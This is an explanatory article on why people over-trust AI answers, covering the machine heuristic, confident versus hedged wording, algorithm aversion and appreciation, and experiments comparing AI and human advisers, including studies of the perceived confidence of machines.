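# Why people take AI answers as objective, and how confident wording affects belief in them

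## What it means to over-trust a machine's claim

People over-trust a machine when they believe or follow its claims more than the accuracy of those claims warrants. Engineers and psychologists have long studied this problem in cockpits, on ships and in factory control rooms, where crews work with automatic equipment that is usually right. The problem now also arises with chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them many questions whose answers they cannot check themselves.

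Suppose a homeowner sends a chatbot a photo of a crack in her kitchen wall and asks whether it matters. The chatbot replies that the crack is cosmetic and needs no repair. She is not an engineer and cannot see inside the wall, so if she believes the answer, she does so for some reason other than the evidence for it. She may trust it because it comes from a computer, which has nothing to sell, unlike a builder who may want the work. Many people also assume that computers judge more objectively than people do, a shortcut psychologists call the machine heuristic. The wording may also persuade her, since the reply contains no "probably" or "I think" and people often assume that a speaker who sounds sure knows the answer, a shortcut called the confidence heuristic. Or she may believe the chatbot because it gave her advice about the boiler last winter that turned out to be right.

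An observer could not tell these reasons apart, because in each case she does not call a surveyor, but some are better than others. A track record is evidence of accuracy, at least on similar questions. A firm tone is evidence only if the chatbot's firm answers are right more often than its tentative ones, and the fact that a computer produced the answer is evidence only if computers judge cracks well.

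Whether trust counts as over-trust depends on the machine's accuracy. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people work with automatic systems, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. The review calls trust that exceeds what the machine can do over-trust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Its examples of over-trust include the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Its examples of distrust include operators in some paper mills, who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit of having them. Deferring to a reliable tool is sensible, so someone who accepts every sum from a pocket calculator does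 not over-trust it.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a well-calibrated chatbot labels each of a hundred answers "90% sure", about ninety should be correct. Lee and See also apply the term to a person's trust, which is well calibrated when it matches the machine's capabilities. They add that trust can be too coarse, as when a person trusts a whole system rather than particular functions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a discussion of lawyers' use of AI, ties sensible checking to knowing which tasks a tool does well and which it does badly. The homeowner's good experience with the boiler may give her little reason to trust the machine about walls.

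Reliance, unlike trust, is a behaviour. It means adopting an answer or acting on it. Over-reliance is adopting wrong answers, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones.

### Changing the label or the wording

Nobody could work out from the homeowner's behaviour alone which reason moved her. An experimenter can, by holding everything fixed except one thing.

To study how people respond to machines in particular, researchers keep the text the same and change the source label, the statement of whether a text or choice comes from an AI or a person. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) showed 202 people a photograph of a person and asked them to guess that person's weight. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. Some participants read that an algorithm had computed the figure from earlier participants' estimates, and others read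 that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm only took the average. Participants moved further towards the advice when the label mentioned an algorithm, and because the advice was the same, the label must explain the difference. This was hardly over-trust, since the person weighed 164 pounds and participants who relied more on the advice ended up closer to the truth.

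In ordinary life the label and the text change together, because AI systems and people write differently. A fuller design crosses the two. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) did this with health texts, some by human professionals and some by a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Each kind of text carried a true label for some readings and a false one for others. These are the average trust scores from its laboratory study:

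| Who wrote the text | Label says "human" | Label says "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Language model | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Readers trusted both texts slightly less when they carried the AI label, but they trusted the AI-written text more under either label. If every label had been truthful, the researchers would have compared 3.78 for the AI-written text with 3.67 for the other and wrongly concluded that readers prefer AI as a source, because the effect of the writing outweighed that of the label. These differences are all small compared with the variation between readings, which had a standard deviation of about 0.6. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), an experiment on financial advice, adds a group that sees no label, so the researchers can also observe how people judge the writing on its own.

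To study the effect of wording, researchers keep the source the same and vary how the claim is worded. Firm wording states a claim without expressing doubt ("the crack is cosmetic"). A hedge is a word or phrase that expresses doubt ("I'm not sure, but the crack looks cosmetic"). Ideally, all readers would see the same answer to the same question from the same chatbot, with firm wording for some and hedged wording for others.

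In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 participants answer twenty logic puzzles, then showed them suggestions from a supposed AI system and let them change their answers. The researchers had scripted ten right suggestions and ten wrong ones, each with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. Participants accepted highly confident suggestions more readily, including wrong ones. However, every participant saw the same level of confidence on the same puzzle, so the puzzles could account for part of the effect if the confident wrong suggestions happened to fall on those where the wrong answer was tempting. Showing each puzzle with high confidence to some people and low confidence to others would rule this out.

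A track record needs a different manipulation again, in which people watch the machine succeed or fail before they decide.

### Rating, believing and acting

Experiments also measure different things. In some, participants rate how objective or trustworthy a source is. In others, they judge whether a particular claim is true, or researchers record what they do. Lee and See distinguish such things using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs influence attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as time, effort and circumstances allow. An effect at one stage may therefore not carry over to the next.

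*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people were entered in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational and more trustworthy than the human advisers, both by more than nine tenths of a standard deviation, a very large difference by the norms of psychology. Yet average donations were £25.80 after the chatbot, £28.30 after a human adviser and £30.40 without advice, and the researchers could not distinguish these differences from chance.

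Two features of the study limit what we can infer from it. It tested more than the effect of labels, since the conversations ran freely and the chatbot wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers. Also, when advisers named a sum, the chatbot and the humans named almost the same one (£36.70 and £35.90 on average), so even participants who followed the advice closely would have given much the same after either conversation. The result therefore shows that admiration for an adviser need not change behaviour, but not that people ignore chatbots they admire.

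Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to wait for its prompt, instead of checking other information. It leads to omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction despite contradictory evidence. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces the term to a study by Mosier and colleagues of pilots in a simulated flight.

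*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA from the late 1990s, describes a follow-up study in which 80 students performed a simplified flying task. Some had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges and other instruments were always right. They still followed, on average, 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They also missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, whereas students without the aid missed 0.18 of them. The aided students relied on it too much on those twelve occasions even though they underestimated its overall reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. They still did better overall than students without the aid, responding correctly to 88.67 of 100 events, against 83.68.

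The word "over-reliance" should describe an outcome without implying a particular state of mind. Alberdi and colleagues object that it and "complacency" are often used to blame the operator. They studied clinicians who read breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas, and found that the software could increase errors even among readers who said they mistrusted it. One mechanism they propose is that false alarms take time and attention to dismiss, which leaves less of both for searching the rest of the image.

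Records of real conversations have the same ambiguity. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify 368,644 exchanges in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied to it. The user asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. They counted the rest as acceptance, which means only that the user carried on without a visible objection. Those users may have believed the answer, checked it elsewhere, or given up on it.

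### How much reliance, and of what kind

When an answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards it. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 40, receives the advice 80 and settles on 60 has moved 20 of the possible 40, which is a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. In the experiment with the photograph, Logg and colleagues found an average weight of 0.45 when the advice was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to other people.

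A weight doesn't show whether the movement was wise. If the true figure in the invented case is 80, a weight of 0.5 is too low, and if it is 40, the advice made a correct guess worse. Logg and colleagues note that a person advised by one randomly chosen other person should generally split the difference, a weight of 0.5, but that people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way. By that standard, even the participants who saw the algorithm label moved too little, especially since their advice averaged the guesses of 415 people and so deserved more weight than one person's guess.

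Some decisions have no correct answer to measure against. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then showed them an AI system's recommended portfolio. 81% changed their allocation, and those who did made about half of the suggested adjustment, which implies an average weight of roughly 0.4 on the AI's advice across the whole group. Employees who saw a riskier recommendation took on more risk than those who saw a cautious one, with no detectable difference in return relative to risk. This is substantial reliance, but calling it over-reliance would require first deciding how much risk each saver ought to bear.

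Most chatbot answers are not numbers, and people either accept or reject them. A user who accepts fewer answers does not necessarily have better judgement, as an invented example shows. A chatbot gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, and three users decide which to accept.

| User | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 | 63 | 27 |
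| Ben | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Carla | 60 | 55 | 5 |

Anna accepts 90% of the chatbot's right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Ben accepts half of each, so he accepts far fewer answers than Anna and adopts fewer wrong ones. Neither can tell right answers from wrong ones, so 70% of the answers each accepts are right, the same as the chatbot's own rate. Carla accepts more answers than Ben, but she is the only one of the three who shows any ability to tell them apart, accepting 79% of the right answers and 17% of the wrong ones.

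*Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates these two quantities with signal detection theory, a statistical method for studying how people tell a signal from noise. Discrimination ability is how well someone tells correct advice from incorrect. Response bias is a general readiness to accept or reject advice whatever its quality, and Anna and Ben differ only in this bias. The best bias depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate, and a bias towards acceptance helps when the AI is. This was the case in the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues. The simulated system was right half the time, while people in a pilot study were right about 26% of the time without help, so a participant who copied every suggestion could expect to beat that average.

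The distinction matters for any attempt to reduce over-trust. A warning that made Anna respond like Ben would cut the wrong answers she accepted from 27 to 15, but raise the right answers she rejected from 7 to 35. An experimenter who counted only the wrong answers accepted would report a success. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure reliance properly, and they make the same criticism of simple agreement rates and trust ratings. They also point out that a person who accepts a right answer may already have had that answer, in which case the machine changed nothing. Twenty of the 22 studies therefore included a procedure that recorded people's own answers before showing them the advice.

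When researchers record people's first answers, they can count both kinds of error. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) did so for teams answering quiz questions with help from two AI systems. The teams missed 3.9% of the chances to gain from correct AI advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right. These percentages have different bases, so they do not show that distrust lost the teams more points than over-trust did. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, however, teams abandoned more than 10% of their correct first answers.

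## The same advice from a computer and from a person

People saw computers as objective long before chatbots existed. In the 1980s and 1990s, the usual computer adviser was the expert system, a program that stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, called production rules, that programmers wrote by hand. A program for landlords, for instance, might contain the rule "if the rent is two months late and the tenant has had a written reminder, then serve notice". An expert system asked the user a series of questions, applied its rules to the answers and offered a conclusion, which the user could accept or override. It applied the same rules to everyone, but those rules could contain the specialists' own errors and biases.

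Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, asked whether people judge a computer's advice by its contents or by what they already believe about computers. Their 84 participants thought expert systems were more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments.

Participants also thought a problem was easier when they read that the advice came from an expert system and it was written as production rules, a chain of if-then steps. Such a chain looks like a calculation, and perhaps it made the problem look like one that a calculation could settle. A person who thinks a problem is easy has less reason to check the answer.

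Neither finding shows that anyone followed bad advice. *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999) examined whether people do, using the elaboration likelihood model. In this theory of persuasion, people weigh arguments when they are motivated and able to, and otherwise rely on simple cues such as the speaker's standing. Of 71 participants who received incorrect advice from an expert system, 36 agreed with it every time and 35 disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, remembered less and found the cases easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and simply trusted the system.

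The participants' own behaviour determined which of these two groups they were in, which weakens the conclusion. Someone who is tired or bored may skim any advice, whether from a computer or a colleague. The experiment links uncritical agreement to shallow reading, but it does not show whether the computer caused the shallow reading.

### The machine heuristic

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar named the belief behind the 1998 result the machine heuristic. In his account, a cue such as the label "AI" brings to mind a general belief about machines, which the user applies to the case at hand without examining it closely. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, distinguish a positive form, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than people, from a negative form, the belief that machines cannot make nuanced, subjective judgements.

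One person can easily hold both beliefs. *Machine heuristic* (2024) introduces a seven-item questionnaire that measures how strongly someone relies on the shortcut. The accompanying descriptions of machines included "expert", "efficient" and "fair", but also "rigid". Fairness and rigidity may even be the same property, since a machine that treats everyone alike also makes no exceptions.

Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, studied both forms of the heuristic in a fact-checking experiment with 291 American adults. Participants saw either an AI or a human fact-checker, which judged stories by the evidence, by features typical of fake news, or without revealing its method. Participants' trust depended on how far the interface triggered each form. The negative form was more likely to arise when the system judged by the evidence, even though participants understood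 that method better than the one based on features. People may see weighing evidence as a task for human judgement and spotting telltale features as something a machine does well.

Liao and colleagues could randomly assign the source and the method, but not people's beliefs. People who already trust AI may also be readier to call machines precise, so the link between belief and trust could run in either direction. If a machine label can bring to mind either precision or a lack of judgement, the theory fits both a rise and a fall in trust. It makes a testable prediction only if researchers say beforehand which of the two ideas a given task will trigger.

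### A nurse, a scientist and a journalist

Several recent experiments found that people favored the advice from a person, or found no difference. In July 2025, for *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults three conversations in which a fictional patient asked for advice. One patient asked whether to eat eggs while trying to lower her cholesterol, another whether to go to the emergency room for chest discomfort, and a third whether to freeze her eggs so that she could have children later. For one group, the adviser was "Nurse Dobson", a licensed nurse who replied through an online patient portal. For another, it was an "AI nurse", described as custom-trained to simulate a health professional, and for the rest it was ChatGPT, described as a general tool not built for clinical use. The researchers excluded anyone who could not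 identify the adviser, so a failure to notice the label cannot explain their results.

On the cholesterol and chest-pain questions, participants gave the human nurse's advice an average credibility rating of 3.53 on a five-point scale, against 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. They also agreed more strongly that the patient should follow the human nurse's advice, but the gap was smaller: 3.36 on a four-point scale, against 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT. On average, they still rated all three advisers above the midpoint of the scale for competence.

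Landrum and colleagues had expected readers to see AI advisers as less politically biased than human ones. To test this, they wrote neutral, conservative and liberal versions of the advice on egg freezing. Readers recognised the conservative slant, but the adviser's identity made no detectable difference to how biased the advice seemed. The typical reader saw no political bias in any version, so an AI label could do little to reduce it. Openly political messages might produce a different result.

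The label did help the AI nurse among participants who were sceptical of medicine, such as those who agreed that they understood their health better than most doctors do. They tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less benevolent, though both correlations were weak (0.18 and −0.13). The researchers suggest that an AI appeals to such people because it is not part of the medical hierarchy. But ChatGPT is not part of it either, and sceptics did not rate it higher than other participants did.

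A German research team compared a chatbot with a scientist and expected the machine heuristic to favour the chatbot. In February 2024 they showed 1,059 adults answers to questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. The information was equivalent in every version but came from either a chatbot called ChatAI or a professor. Participants rated the professor's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 5.11. They rated the credibility of the information at 5.38 when it came from the professor and 4.96 when it came from the chatbot. They also judged the professor to be more objective, the reverse of what Dijkstra and colleagues had found with expert systems.

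Objectivity still mattered to these participants, but they didn't assume that the machine was more objective than the professor. Those who thought a source was objective nearly always thought it was trustworthy, and the professor's lead in perceived objectivity statistically accounted for most of the lead in perceived trustworthiness. The answers ended by recommending the sunscreen. A recommendation calls for judgement as well as facts, so it may have triggered the negative form of the heuristic.

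The same team had tried to lower people's opinion of the chatbot in an October 2023 experiment with 508 adults. Half of them read a disclaimer that ChatAI's data sources were unknown and the quality of its answers uncertain. The disclaimer had no detectable effect on perceived trustworthiness or credibility. It slightly lowered perceived objectivity, but by less than the smallest effect the team had decided in advance to count as meaningful. More than half of the participants failed a check on what they had read about the data sources, but excluding them made little difference to the results.

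Experiments on news show smaller differences. Kim, Lee and Park pooled the results of such experiments and found that readers rated news as slightly less credible when the label named an AI as the author. The difference was larger when a person had actually written the article. Ptaszek and Metzger (2026), in *Equally Credible?*, found that people rated news articles and social media posts as about equally credible under AI and human labels, with a slight advantage for posts labelled as human. Participants used similar clues, and a similar number of them, to judge both kinds of text. Their prior attitudes to AI did not affect their ratings, which counts against the idea that a label works by calling up what readers already believe about machines.

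Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, measured belief in the machine heuristic directly. They showed 233 people a short post, either accurate or inaccurate, on the profile of a human journalist or an AI news bot. Across the whole sample, the type of profile had no significant effect on perceived credibility, objectivity, bias or accuracy. They call this the "evanishing effect", in which people recognise the source but do not systematically change their judgement because of it.

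People who endorsed the heuristic more strongly rated the source as more credible and objective and less biased. This association held across a sample in which many participants had seen a human journalist, so the questionnaire may partly measure a general willingness to believe what one reads, rather than only a belief about machines. The researchers found a difference between bot and journalist only among strong believers in the heuristic, in an analysis they ran after their main tests. The study had 233 participants, so that subgroup was small and the result needs repeating.

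### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists who study forecasting have had a similar disagreement under different names. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, which here means any formula or rule that makes predictions from data. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) proposed that seeing an algorithm make mistakes leads people to abandon it. They suggest that a driver who shrugs off picking a slow route may stop trusting a GPS device that makes the same mistake.

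In their first study, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well past business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Before the main task, one group saw fifteen of the model's predictions beside the students' true results, a second made fifteen predictions of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth went straight to the main task. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

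Across five studies of this kind, people who had watched the model perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. The model was the better forecaster in every study, so they trusted it less than its accuracy justified, and their choice lost them money on average.

Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to give more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues also found it outside the weight-guessing experiment. When participants predicted the chart positions of songs, they gave the advice a weight of 0.37 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.21 if they thought it came from other people. When they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers, many of them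 specialists in judgement and decision-making, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected participants to rely more on the human advice.

The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 studies, participants who had seen no predictions chose the algorithm at least as often as the human. People seem to start with a favourable or neutral view of algorithms and revise it after seeing errors. *Credibility and Computing Technology*, an article for computing professionals, describes the same pattern for computers in general: users want to trust them and usually do, but wrong information undermines that trust, often permanently.

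In Dijkstra's 1999 experiment, half of the participants agreed with wrong advice every time. Logg and colleagues cite this as evidence that a preference for algorithms can survive their errors. But these participants had barely studied the advice, so they may not have noticed that it was wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants each prediction next to the true result, which made errors obvious. Someone who asks a chatbot about a crack in the wall is more like Dijkstra's participants, because no one shows her the correct answer afterwards.

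### Why the results differ

Visible errors cannot explain all of the disagreement, because most of the label experiments did not show participants a record of right and wrong answers. The experiments also differ in which person they compared with the machine and in the subject of the advice.

| Experiment | Human source | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra and colleagues | Human adviser | Problems with reasoned advice | Computer seen as more objective and rational |
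| Logg and colleagues | Other participants | Weight, songs, attraction | More weight on the algorithm's advice |
| Landrum and colleagues | Licensed nurse | Health | Nurse's advice more credible |
| German chatbot experiment | Professor | Sunscreen | Professor more trustworthy and objective |
| Ptaszek and Metzger | Human author | News articles and posts | Mostly equal |
| Jung and colleagues | Journalist | Short factual posts | No overall difference |

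The choice of human adviser probably explains a good deal of the difference in results. Logg and colleagues compared the algorithm with ordinary participants, who had no special knowledge of songs or strangers' tastes. A nurse has a licence and years of training, and a professor has an academic post. Changing the label from "AI" to "licensed nurse" therefore changes the adviser's apparent qualifications as well as whether the adviser seems human. Readers who prefer the nurse could be favouring qualified people over unproven software, with no general prejudice against machines.

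Logg and colleagues tested part of this explanation in a single experiment. They asked 403 people to estimate how a US state ranked in its number of airline passengers, and to choose which estimate would determine their bonus. Of those choosing between a statistical model and another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% of those choosing between the model and their own estimate. Average confidence in the model was almost the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72 out of 5), so the difference came from what participants thought of the human alternative. The comparison between a stranger and a professional relies on separate studies, which also differ in other ways.

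Describing the machine as more or less competent had little effect. Landrum and colleagues found no significant difference in credibility between the AI nurse and ChatGPT, although participants had read that only the AI nurse was trained for the job. The German disclaimer did not measurably reduce trust. Participants may already have had firm opinions about AI, or may have paid little attention to the descriptions. In the forecasting studies, by contrast, participants saw the model's actual results, and this changed their choices.

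Qin and colleagues (2025) give more weight to the type of task. Their meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies that compared reactions to AI and to people. They propose that people favour AI only when they think it more capable than a human at the task and see no need for a personal approach. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations on average, and elsewhere they preferred humans by 0.50. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task where people favour AI, and therapy and job interviews as examples where they favour humans.

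This explains some of the results in the table. A patient with chest discomfort wants someone to consider her particular case, while a guess at a song's chart position doesn't concern anyone personally. It even fits the attraction experiment, where participants predicted a stranger's taste and didn't need anyone to understand their own.

The results for sunscreen and news are harder to reconcile with Qin and colleagues' account. Neither subject requires much personal attention, yet the professor did better than the chatbot on sunscreen. In another experiment, 301 readers found identical articles on finance, weather and sport less credible when they were attributed to AI rather than to a journalist, though weather and sports results seem well suited to a machine. Qin and colleagues could reply that readers thought the human more capable even there, but this would help only if perceived capability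 were measured separately. Otherwise, any preference for a human could count as evidence that people thought the machine less capable.

Results also vary with the year of the research. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers. On average, responses to AI were 0.21 standard deviations less favourable than responses to the alternative, but this aversion shrank over time and was close to zero in the most recent years, especially for judgements of competence and performance. A summary of the same title from Esade, Valenzuela's business school, reports that resistance has fallen especially since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The nearly equal ratings in the 2026 news experiments fit this trend.

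But the trend cannot explain the oldest and newest results in the table. People already thought the computer more objective in 1998, and the nurse still had an advantage in July 2025. The term for the machine has also changed, from "expert system" to "algorithm" to "ChatGPT", and each term may give people a different idea of how the machine works. An expert system followed explicit rules, so it is easier to understand why people believed it was rational than why they believe the same of a chatbot.

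The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found that people's preference for AI was stronger with physical robots than with algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots. Both reviews also cover far more than labels on advice, from transport to recruitment, so their averages are a rough guide to how people read a chatbot's answer. The results behind the average of −0.21 vary so widely that a new study could plausibly find anything from −1.20, a very strong preference for the human, to 0.78, a strong preference for the AI.

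Of these explanations, the quality of the human alternative has the most direct support, because Logg and colleagues varied it while keeping the task and the model the same. Many more studies support the type of task as an explanation, but most of that evidence comes from comparing separate studies after the fact. An experiment could test both explanations by giving several groups the same advice, telling each group that it came from a chatbot, a layperson or a professional, and repeating the comparison for personal and impersonal questions.

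### What the label alone does

A label saying who wrote an answer often influences readers less than the answer itself. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which 846 participants compared answers to popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow. Each pair contained one answer by a person and one by a language model, and only some participants could see which was which. Both groups preferred the AI's answers overall. Knowing the source raised the odds of choosing the human answer by about 12%, too little to reverse the preference.

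The 12% figure is uncertain because the researchers calculated their margin of error by grouping respondents only by gender, which leaves too few groups for a reliable estimate. Participants preferred the AI answers when they did not know that a machine had written them, so the preference does not show a belief in machine objectivity. The AI answers were also longer, averaging 1,854 to 2,265 characters depending on the model, compared with 1,515 for the human answers.

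In the health experiment, Landrum and colleagues varied whether the advice matched common expectations. Some participants read that the patient should cut down on saturated fat and go straight to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others read that she could eat full-fat dairy if she ate fewer carbohydrates, and that she should treat the discomfort as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely in her case. Both versions were accurate, but participants rated the expected advice 3.46 for credibility and the unexpected advice 3.12. That gap of 0.34 is about as large as the one between the human nurse and the AI advisers. Participants' ratings of whether the patient should follow the advice differed by 0.28 between the expected and unexpected versions, roughly twice the difference made by the label.

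The effect of a label may also depend on whether the text is true. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) showed 433 people AI-generated science texts, some correct and some false, with and without a statement that AI had produced them. The statement lowered the credibility of the correct texts and raised that of the false ones, which narrowed the difference between them. Greater caution alone would have lowered the credibility of both. The size of the effect depended on how negative readers' attitudes to AI were.

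## Identical choices, different perceived confidence

In most of the label experiments so far, people rated how credible or objective a source was. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, asked people how confident it seemed. Confidence differs from credibility because an adviser can be sure of something the listener knows to be false. But if people rely on the confidence heuristic, perceived confidence will affect which answers they accept.

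People show how sure they are through their words, their tone of voice and how quickly they answer. Machines often give few of these signals, and Colombatto and Fleming wanted to know how people judge a machine's confidence without them. They ran seven preregistered experiments, meaning they published their plans before collecting the data.

### Watching someone else choose

In the first experiment, 113 people began by doing a visual task themselves. Two squares of black and white speckle appeared side by side, and one also contained faint stripes. Participants pressed a key to show which square they thought had the stripes, then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The program made the stripes fainter or clearer until participants were right roughly 60 to 75% of the time.

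Participants then watched other agents do the same task. Two squares appeared, and after a short delay a highlight marked the one the agent had chosen. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to show how confident they thought the agent had been. They did this for 88 choices by "another participant" and 88 by a robot, with the order of agents randomized. A picture showed each agent from behind, facing the squares.

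Both agents, the person and the robot, were simulated. For each observer, the researchers generated both agents' choices from the records of one earlier volunteer. Those records determined how often an agent was right at each level of difficulty and how long it took. The program drew each choice at random, so the two sets of choices were not copies of each other, but they were produced by the same rules.

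Observers used sensible cues, giving higher ratings to faster choices and to correct ones (55.3 on average, against 44.6 for wrong ones). Nobody told them which choices were correct, but they could see the squares for themselves. Clearer stripes raised their ratings when the agent chose correctly and lowered them slightly when it chose wrongly. People's confidence in their own choices follows the same pattern, presumably because someone who misses an obvious target often realises the mistake a moment later.

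### The illusion of confidence

Observers nevertheless rated the robot's confidence at 54.2 on average and the person's at 45.7. Colombatto and Fleming call this gap an illusion of confidence. The same rules produced both agents' behaviour, so observers must have misjudged at least one of them, but the gap alone doesn't show whether they overrated the robot or underrated the person. At the end, observers also rated the robot more trustworthy and, by a wider margin, more competent.

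The second experiment made both agents behave more like a machine. A trained neural network determined their accuracy, and they made every choice in about a quarter of a second. The third removed the pictures and replaced the word "robot" with "computer algorithm". The fourth replaced the stripes with a general-knowledge task, in which agents chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. The table gives the average confidence ratings, including those from the sixth experiment, which was about emotions.

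| Experiment | Observers | Task | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | Finding stripes, human-like timing | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| 2 | 109 | Finding stripes, machine-like timing | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| 3 | 56 | Finding stripes, no pictures of agents | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| 4 | 59 | Comparing countries' populations | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| 6 | 60 | Naming the emotion on a face | 69.9 | 70.3 |

The general-knowledge experiment has the cleanest design. Ten volunteers had each answered 176 questions, and each observer saw one volunteer's answers, which the program had randomly labelled as coming from a person or an algorithm. Even the answers attributed to an algorithm were a real person's, including that person's hesitation. The gap was 4 points, about half as large as in the first experiment.

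This gap is also the least secure of the four. The researchers' analysis accounted for some observers giving higher ratings than others, but apparently not for some favouring the algorithm more than others do. That omission tends to make a result look more certain than it is, and this result only narrowly passed the usual test of statistical significance. The final ratings of competence don't have this problem, because each observer gave only one per agent, and they were also higher for the algorithm.

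In the fifth experiment, which measured behavior, 52 participants chose a square, saw which one another participant or a computer algorithm had chosen, and could then change their minds. The adviser disagreed with them on 36% of trials, and they switched on about 30% of those. Colombatto and Fleming report that participants switched more often when the advice came from the algorithm, although it was no more accurate than the person's. Logg and colleagues found a similar preference for an algorithm over other participants.

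The size of this effect is unclear because the published figures are inconsistent. The statistical model gives an estimate of 1.87 for the algorithm and 0.45 for the person. These appear to be log-odds, a scale on which 0 means an even chance. Converted to percentages, they would mean that participants switched 87% of the time for the algorithm and 61% for the person, which is impossible if they switched on only 30% of such trials overall. The figures would make sense as estimates of how often participants kept their first choice, but then the person would have been the more persuasive adviser. That reading is less likely because participants rated the algorithm as more trustworthy, and trust in an adviser was associated with taking its advice. The data are public, so a new analysis could settle the question. Until then, the experiment is weaker evidence about behaviour than the others are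 about perceived confidence.

### Reading emotions

The sixth experiment used a task that many people would consider less suited to a machine. Agents looked at photographs of faces and chose which of six emotions each face showed. As in the general-knowledge experiment, all the answers came from real people, and the program labelled them at random.

This time the illusion did not appear. The average ratings were almost equal, and observers did not rate the algorithm as significantly more trustworthy or competent. The researchers' margin of error allows a gap of only about two points in either direction, though their method of analysis may make that margin too narrow.

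The order in which observers saw the agents affected their ratings. Those who saw the algorithm first rated it 68.9 and the person 73.2, while those who saw the person first rated the person 67.4 and the algorithm 71.0. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that watching people make mistakes raised observers' opinion of the algorithm, and participants did say afterwards that some of the human choices had surprised them. A simpler explanation may be that ratings of both agents rose during the task, so whichever agent came second would tend to be rated higher.

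The reason the illusion disappeared is uncertain. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that a low opinion of the machine's ability offset a general tendency to see machines as sure of themselves. Observers may have thought that a machine without feelings would be bad at recognising them. That alone should have made the person seem more confident than the algorithm, which did not happen overall. Alternatively, observers may have paid more attention to speed, which was the same for both agents.

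The task was only partly subjective. The researchers counted each answer as right or wrong, and observers attributed more confidence to the right ones. The experiment did not include more subjective questions, such as whether a city should build more housing, where people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the answer.

### Beliefs about accuracy

These six experiments cannot show why the machine seemed more confident, because changing the label from "person" to "algorithm" changes everything people associate with the source. One such association is the belief that machines are accurate, which is part of the machine heuristic. The seventh experiment changed this belief directly.

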